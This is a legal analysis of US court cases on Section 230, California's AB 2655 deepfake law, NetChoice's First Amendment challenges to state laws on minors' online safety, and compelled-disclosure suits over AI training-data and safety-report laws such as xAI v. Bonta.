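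Congress passed Section 230 after courts had ruled that an online service that removed some offensive posts became liable for the ones it missed. Its central clause, § 230(c)(1), provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. In the Ninth Circuit, this protection applies when the defendant provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information comes from another person. Section 230(e)(3) then bars any state claim or liability inconsistent with the protection.

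California accepted that X and Rumble met the first and last conditions, since they run online services and their users supply the posts. The parties disputed whether AB 2655 treated the platforms as publishers.

Whether Section 230 protects a platform that fails to remove a deepfake depends on where the legal duty to remove it comes from. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs. A Yahoo employee promised to remove them and did not. The Ninth Circuit rejected her claim that Yahoo was negligent in leaving the profiles up, because deciding what to withdraw is a publisher's job. But it let her pursue a claim over the broken promise, because that duty came from what Yahoo had told her.

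Mendez analyzed AB 2655 the same way. Removing posts is plainly a publisher's decision, and he compared labelling to editing because a label changes how a post appears. He reasoned that the reporting duty also treated platforms as publishers, because it existed to support removal and labelling.

The last step is the weakest, because a duty to accept and answer complaints does not by itself make a platform take anything down. A few days earlier, in *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), the Ninth Circuit had barred claims over Twitter's failure to remove child sexual abuse material but allowed a claim that its reporting system was defective. Mendez also rejected the reporting duty under § 230(c)(2)(B), which shields a service from liability for giving people the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. He treated a reporting tool as such a means and objected that the state could punish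 a platform whose tool it considered inadequate. This reading is strained, because the clause protects companies that offer a tool, and AB 2655 would also have penalised a company that offered none.

He nevertheless refused to save the reporting duty, saying, "No parts of A.B. 2655 can be salvaged", according to Courthouse News' *Federal judge rebukes California laws targeting misinformation* (2025). The state Senate Judiciary Committee had predicted a Section 230 challenge before the bill passed.

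Mendez also accepted that platforms would find compliance nearly impossible, partly because the 2026 elections involved at least 866 "candidates". That count is too high because X Corp.'s breakdown includes 539 county and city clerks, who are election officials rather than candidates under the statute. The error made little practical difference, since platforms would have had to assess fakes of the clerks too.

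### Whom the orders protect

Early reports disagreed about whom the ruling covered, a question two later court orders settled. Courthouse News wrote that it applied only to X Corp. and Rumble. *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025) described a victory for the content creators as well.

Mendez entered judgment on 20 August for X Corp. and Rumble alone. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) bars the state's Attorney General and Secretary of State from enforcing any part of the law against those two companies. He also declared that applying the law to "any such provider" would violate Section 230, but the injunction does not cover other providers.

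This left Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert at risk, because YouTube or Facebook might still have removed their posts to comply. On 28 August Mendez approved their agreement with the state, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025). The two officials may not enforce AB 2655 against any provider of an interactive computer service, and the order names Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. In return, the judge did not have to rule on the creators' constitutional claims. Meta and Google benefit from the agreement, although they were not parties to it. The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

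Candidates and local prosecutors could also sue under AB 2655, but neither order names them. A candidate could therefore still try to sue YouTube, which would have to raise Section 230 in its own defence.

### The appeal

California appealed on 19 September 2025 (*Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, No. 25-6138). In January 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The only § 230(c)(1) condition still in dispute is whether the law treats platforms as publishers.

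California argues that Section 230 does not apply because publishers have editorial discretion, and AB 2655 leaves platforms none by requiring them to remove whatever it covers. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids forcing a service to make a particular publishing decision. X's argument is stronger. By California's reasoning, a state could escape Section 230 by making its law stricter, for example by ordering platforms to delete every post that criticises the governor.

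California next argues that platforms need only respond to reports, not monitor what users post. This argument has some support in *Calise v. Meta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit asked whether a legal duty would require a company to monitor other people's content. X answers that removing content is a publisher's activity too, and that platforms would have had to watch for copies of posts they had removed. An older Fourth Circuit case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), is also against the state. Someone had posted fake advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran told AOL and later sued it for responding too slowly. The court held that his complaints did not make AOL liable, partly because a company liable after every complaint would tend to delete whatever people complained about.

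The state also argues that the platforms' duty is to obey a statute, not to act as publishers. As X points out, that argument would exempt every statute from Section 230. The Ninth Circuit has also applied Section 230's protection to statutory claims before.

X has joined the other plaintiffs' request for a ruling on free speech grounds if Section 230 is not enough. The other plaintiffs argue that California has not shown that the content it targets ever deceived a voter. Several outside groups filed briefs on their side in March 2026. NetChoice warned that a duty to take down reported content leads platforms to remove too much. The Washington Legal Foundation's brief, summarised in its *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026), put Section 230 first and the First Amendment second. The Liberty Justice Center's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026) relied on free speech and argued that true information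 can still reach voters.

As of early December 2026, news outlets had reported no oral argument or decision. A win for California might not last, because the case would probably return to Mendez, who would have to decide the free speech claims he set aside. He has already held that a law with a similar definition of deepfakes violates the First Amendment.

### California v. Meta

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit made Section 230 less useful to companies that are already being sued. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Facebook and Instagram of encouraging addiction and failing to protect young users. Citing Section 230, Meta asked the trial judge to dismiss many of the claims. She refused in part, and Meta appealed without waiting for the cases to end.

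A defendant can usually appeal before a final judgment only if waiting would destroy the right it claims, as when an official has a right not to stand trial at all. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that Section 230 gives no right to avoid trial. It is a defence to liability, which an appeals court can still enforce after a final judgment. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) objected in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that companies will have to fight long and costly cases first.

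The ruling matters much less when a platform sues to block a statute. X and Rumble were the plaintiffs, so they were not trying to avoid a trial. Federal law also lets the losing side appeal immediately from an order granting or refusing an injunction. If anything, companies now have more reason to challenge a state law before anyone uses it against them.

Parts of Nguyen's opinion may even help X. She called § 230(e)(3) "simply a preemption provision". She also suggested that Congress may have barred any inconsistent "cause of action", as well as "liability", to cover suits for injunctions. Because AB 2655 authorised only suits for court orders, this reading would answer an argument that the law imposed no liability.

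### A user's deepfake and a company's own

Suppose a woman uses software on her own computer to make a fake photograph of a candidate for governor taking a bribe, and posts it on X. A state law that makes X remove the picture conflicts with Section 230, because she supplied it and removal is a publisher's decision. If she instead asks Grok, xAI's model, to make the same picture, and the state penalises xAI for generating it, xAI has to show that the information came from somebody else to claim Section 230's protection.

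That is difficult under § 230(f)(3), which defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Because of the words "in part", a user and a company can both be providers of the same image. Nguyen repeated in the Meta case that services remain liable for "the creation of content".

The leading case on partial responsibility is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A site for finding flatmates required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation, whether they had children and whom they were willing to live with. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped to develop those answers, and so could face a housing discrimination claim over them. Section 230 still protected the site from claims over what users wrote in an open comments box. Under the court's test, a service loses that protection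 if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful.

xAI could argue that the woman asked for the bribe, so she supplied the unlawful part and Grok was a neutral tool like a word processor. It could cite *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (2003), in which a dating site kept its protection after a user filled in its questionnaire to create a false profile of an actress. But that user chose every answer. Grok's user supplies a sentence, and the model supplies the face, the envelope of cash and the lighting. Election deepfake laws punish pictures that look authentic, and it is the model that makes this one look authentic. xAI's position would be worse still if the woman had asked only for the candidate at a rally and Grok had added the bribe.

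Courts had little occasion to decide the point in the early chatbot cases. Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230, when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the *Garcia* suit in 2025. That May, a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law and ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host's suit over a false ChatGPT statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. xAI itself appears not to have raised Section 230 in its Minnesota suit over AI-made nude images, for which AI Challenge Watch lists only First Amendment theories.

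Scholars had already set out both positions. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that Section 230 does not protect AI companies from libel claims, because their own programs compose the words. Jess Miers, a lawyer who writes on internet law, argued the same year that it should protect them, because a model responds to users' prompts and draws on text other people wrote. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, said in January 2026, during the controversy over Grok's sexualised images, that the law does not cover what chatbots generate. Courts give little weight to a legislator's comments thirty years after a vote, but his view fits the wording of the definition.

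### Which state AI laws Section 230 can reach

Section 230 is strongest against state laws that make platforms remove, label or filter AI-made content that users post. It may also preempt part of AB 853, a 2025 California law. From January 2027, that law requires large platforms to show users the provenance data attached to a post, which is information in the file about how it was made. Mendez's comparison of labels to editing would help a platform challenge that duty, although California could reply that displaying data already in a file is not editing. Congress can impose such duties itself, as it did in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent.

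The Section 230 argument does not apply well to laws on AI developers. A requirement that a company watermark its model's images concerns the company's own output. A duty to publish a safety report or describe training data makes a developer speak about itself and does not hold it responsible for a user's post. The argument applies even less to Colorado's law on hiring and lending systems, because an employer that rejects an applicant based on a software score is making a decision rather than hosting what someone else wrote.

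## NetChoice's suits and the challenges to forced disclosure

NetChoice is a trade association of online businesses, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Netflix and X. It usually sues before a state law takes effect, argues that the law is invalid on its face, and asks for a preliminary injunction. That way, its members do not have to comply or risk a penalty first, and a single case can invalidate a whole statute. The Justice Department could challenge state AI laws in the same way. But the method has worked less well since 2024, when the Supreme Court made facial challenges harder in a case NetChoice had brought.

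### The test in *Moody v. NetChoice*

In 2021 Florida and Texas restricted how large platforms remove or demote users' posts. NetChoice challenged both laws on their face. One appeals court ruled mostly for NetChoice in the Florida case, and another ruled for Texas. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court set aside both rulings because the appeals courts had considered little beyond the main feeds of sites such as Facebook and YouTube.

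Under *Moody*, a judge hearing a facial challenge must first work out all the activities and companies the law covers. The judge then decides which applications of the law violate the First Amendment and weighs them against the rest. Suppose a state bars apps from using personal data to rank what they show. The ban might violate a social network's rights but be lawful for an app that ranks nearby taxis. If most of the ban's applications are lawful, as with the taxi app, the facial challenge fails, even though the social network could still win a case of its own. The plaintiff must supply the evidence about all the other apps.

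The Court also explained, in the platforms' favour, that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to carry. It did not decide whether a platform also expresses itself through a feed that responds only to a user's behaviour.

The Florida case will go to trial. In June 2026 Judge Robert Hinkle, who had first blocked the law five years earlier, refused summary judgment to both sides, as Masnick and Gellis report on the technology blog Techdirt.

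### The Age-Appropriate Design Code

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. It covers businesses whose online services children are likely to use, and an intentional violation can cost $7,500 per child. NetChoice sued before the law took effect, and in 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked all of it.

The Ninth Circuit reviewed Freeman's order in August 2024, weeks after *Moody*. Judge Milan Smith (2024), in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, upheld the injunction against requiring businesses to report on the risks their services pose to children, including exposure to harmful content, and to reduce those risks. The facial challenge to this requirement worked because every covered business had to write the same kind of report and so faced the same First Amendment problem. The court sent most of the rest of the order back to Freeman because she had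 not applied the *Moody* test.

NetChoice then challenged the whole act through its definition of who is covered. It argued that every duty in the act depends on content, because nobody can tell whether children are likely to use a service without looking at its content. Freeman agreed in March 2025 and blocked the act again.

On 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that order. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Smith (2026) noted that the definition contains six alternative tests. Some concern content, such as whether a service features cartoons, but two depend only on whether children make up a significant part of the audience. A payment app could meet those two whatever it publishes. NetChoice had offered no evidence about such apps, although Smith wrote that it "is presumably aware of the expectations for a facial challenge". The court also lifted the injunction against a duty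 to estimate users' ages. A business can avoid that duty by giving everyone the privacy protections meant for children, so the duty may not restrict any content.

NetChoice kept its injunction against four limits on the use of children's data and a ban on "dark patterns", which are designs that steer people into choices. It won on these rules because they were too vague. One forbids using a child's data in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. California gave the example of connecting a child with an abuser, but Smith thought the harder cases were lost sleep and hurt feelings. Another phrase, "best interests of children", comes from family law, where a judge studies one child's circumstances, but a company cannot do that for every child who might open its app.

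Both sides claimed to have won. In an online statement quoted by Legal Newsline, a NetChoice lawyer called the ruling "essentially a death knell" for the law. In *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), the privacy group EPIC, which had supported the state, called the injunction a small victory because the legislature can replace the vague words. EPIC is right that a vagueness ruling leaves a state free to try again. For now, several of the act's most consequential provisions remain blocked, according to the law firm Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). Many others took effect on 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026).

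Freeman had also found NetChoice unlikely to win its claims under Section 230, federal children's privacy law or the dormant Commerce Clause, partly because the parties had barely argued them. Interstate commerce is the first ground in Trump's executive order, so a federal lawyer who relies on it will need a much fuller argument than NetChoice's.

### California's law on addictive feeds

SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. These feeds use data about the viewer to choose which posts by other people to show. Without that consent, a platform may show a girl posts from accounts she has asked to follow, but it may not send her more dieting videos because she lingered on others.

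Judge Edward Davila left most of the law in place in December 2024. The Ninth Circuit largely agreed in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* on 9 September 2025, in an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson. NetChoice's facial challenge to the feed rules failed because it had not shown that their unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the constitutional ones. It also could not sue over its members' own feeds, because each algorithm works differently and the members had not joined the case. Nelson considered it too early to rule on the duty to check users' ages, which starts on 1 January 2027.

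NetChoice won on one other provision, which required platforms to hide like counts from minors. The court treated the rule as content-based because it depended on what a platform says about a post, and held that it failed strict scrutiny. California could instead have encouraged platforms to offer voluntary filters, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025). A rule that makes minors' accounts private by default passed intermediate scrutiny.

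Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own as-applied challenges, with evidence about their own feeds, and also lost. On 5 August 2026 Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, held that they had not shown that their personalised feeds were expression. The companies argued that they use a feed to tell users "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that an algorithm predicts what each user will watch or like and expresses no view about the content. He called the result "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A rule against hate speech does express the company's own judgment, and SB 976 leaves platforms free to enforce such rules.

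The companies have reasonable grounds for appeal. Davila treated filtering and ranking posts as separate steps, but the companies' systems do both in one process, and *Moody* treated the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube as expressive when the companies apply their own standards there. His description of feeds as "dumb pipes" came from Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion, not from the majority. A magazine editor who prints whatever readers enjoy still chooses what to print, but the editor has read the articles, and Davila's point was that nobody at the platform makes an equivalent choice.

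He later refused to suspend enforcement during the appeal, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). The law firm adds that a feed too passive to count as the platform's speech should at least qualify for Section 230. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that California filed its appeal brief in early October. The case is pending.

Davila's reasoning would also help a state argue that a chatbot's answers are not its developer's speech. The developer could reply that it trains the model to follow written rules, which are more like a platform's content standards than a prediction of what a user will click.

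### Other states and *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

NetChoice kept winning in trial courts after *Moody*, often because a state had defined social media by its content. Mississippi's law, for example, covered sites for "social interaction" but not those for news, sports or games. A judge who finds such a definition content-based can apply strict scrutiny to the whole law. The Ninth Circuit distinguished these cases from the challenge to the Design Code, which also covers businesses that publish nothing.

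In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny because a state may keep such material from children, and checking adults' ages burdens their rights only incidentally. States now cite the case in defence of age checks on social media. NetChoice can answer that most posts there are lawful for children to see, so the Court's reason for applying intermediate scrutiny is absent.

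Courts have split on these laws. Masnick and Gellis connect the Texas decision with the Sixth Circuit's June 2026 ruling for Ohio, which they criticise for accepting one-sided evidence of harm to children. That month a Nebraska judge blocked age checks and parental consent requirements, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). Kalau's *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit* (2026) describes another win for NetChoice. The group can also try again to block Tennessee's law, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026), but it lost in Florida, as Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reports.

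| State | Law | Result | Ground | Status at last report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Age checks and parental consent for social media | Permanent injunction, March 2025 | Content-based definition of social media | State appealed |
| Mississippi | Age checks and parental consent | Preliminary injunction, June 2025; appeals court suspended it | Content-based definition | In force; Supreme Court declined to intervene, August 2025 |
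| Virginia | One-hour default daily limit for under-16s | Preliminary injunction, February 2026 | Likely First Amendment violation | Blocked, August 2026 |
| Nebraska | Age checks, parental consent and a monitoring dashboard for parents | Preliminary injunction against the first two, June 2026 | Likely violation of users' and companies' speech rights | Dashboard duty stands |
| Ohio | Parental consent for under-16s | Sixth Circuit ruled for the state, June 2026 | Majority stressed harm to children | State won on appeal |
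| Tennessee | Parental consent for under-18s | Appeals court revived NetChoice's request for an injunction, August 2026 | Trial judge had found no irreparable harm | Request still open |
| Florida | No accounts for under-14s; parental consent at 14 and 15 | Eleventh Circuit reversed an injunction, October 2026 | Earlier order in the case found the law content-neutral | State may enforce |

The Mississippi case shows that a strong speech claim may not be enough to block a law while the case proceeds. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, but he voted to leave it in force because NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favoured it.

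### Reports of opinion and reports of fact

Other suits concern what a state can make a company say. On 13 November 2026 NetChoice sued New York over a law that makes websites display warnings written by the state, according to the association's announcement, *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026). Such warnings raise the same compelled speech problem as AB 2839's label for satire. AI transparency laws usually require a report in the company's own words instead.

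The main precedent against such reports comes from X Corp.'s challenge to AB 587, a 2022 California law. Large social media companies had to tell the state twice a year whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and, after an amendment, drug distribution. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category and what they had done about them. Companies that omitted or misstated information faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

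The trial judge upheld the law under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). That case lets a state require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. He reasoned that the law only required a company to describe policies it already had.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed in September 2024. Judge Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, held that the reports were not commercial speech, that strict scrutiny applied and that the law probably failed it. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes his statement that the reports made each company reveal "its policy opinion about contentious issues". A company that must say whether it treats a post about immigration as hate speech has to take a side. The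 facial challenge succeeded because the reporting duty raised the same problem for every company. Smith did not rule on the duties to disclose the terms themselves and to describe generally how the company enforces them. X had not appealed over the duty to post its terms publicly.

AB 2013, California's law on AI training data, requires less opinion from developers. Since January 2026, developers of publicly available generative AI have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, including its sources, roughly how many data points it has, when they collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator might learn which dataset a developer used but not whether it contained her drawings.

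xAI sued in late 2025, relying on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. In the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length, he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. A doctor, for example, might want to know whether a model's training data included medical research. xAI argued that California was trying to influence Grok's views by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this, and noted that the words about bias that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that backed the bill.

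Although xAI had proposed the *Zauderer* test, he applied the stricter one from *Central Hudson* (1980), a form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech under which a rule must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Even under that test, he found that xAI had shown only a "distinct possibility" of winning, not the required likelihood. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He also rejected xAI's vagueness claim for now, partly because the company seemed to know what a "dataset" was.

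xAI could still win with better evidence. If the summaries are too general to help anyone choose a model, California will struggle to show that they advance its interest. But the more general they are, the harder it is for xAI to show that they reveal trade secrets.

On appeal, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). California answered in a brief that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in favour of greater transparency (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). At the argument on 18 November, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

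A state needs to explain the purpose of a required disclosure even when it covers facts rather than opinions. SB 976 also required platforms to publish how many minors used their services. Davila blocked that requirement in 2024 because he could not see how publishing the number would protect children. California did not appeal.

### What the task force can use against AI transparency laws

*X Corp.* and the 2024 Design Code ruling are the best precedents against the state disclosure laws that Trump's executive order targets. They help most where a law makes a developer give its opinion on a disputed subject, such as whether its model is biased or which of its lawful answers might harm a child. They help much less against a law like AB 2013. The states can cite Bernal's order in their defense, though it does not bind other judges.

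Safety reports fall between these examples because they combine facts, such as test results, with judgments, such as a conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, the largest AI developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Bernal's reasoning fits these reports imperfectly, because they are meant more to protect the public than to help customers choose a product. A challenger could therefore argue that they are not commercial speech and that strict scrutiny applies. California could reply that its interest in preventing mass casualties is far stronger than its interest in learning how X defines hate speech, and that describing its own tests does not require a developer to take sides in a political debate.

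If the task force supports a facial challenge, a reporting duty is the best target. The same three Ninth Circuit judges decided *X Corp.* and both Design Code appeals. They accepted facial challenges to duties that made every company write the same kind of report, but rejected a facial challenge to a definition that covered many different businesses. An automated-decision law like Colorado's resembles that definition because it can cover a bank's credit model, a landlord's screening software and a chatbot. The challenger would have to show how the law affects all of them.

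The department is badly placed to do that. NetChoice could not challenge the feed rules on its members' behalf without evidence from each of them, and the department knows even less about how private companies' systems work. It would need evidence from companies that may not want to disclose it. A failed facial challenge can also help other states. The Ninth Circuit used its 2025 ruling on SB 976 against NetChoice in the Design Code case six months later. EPIC has pointed out that newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid the vague terms that NetChoice successfully challenged in California.
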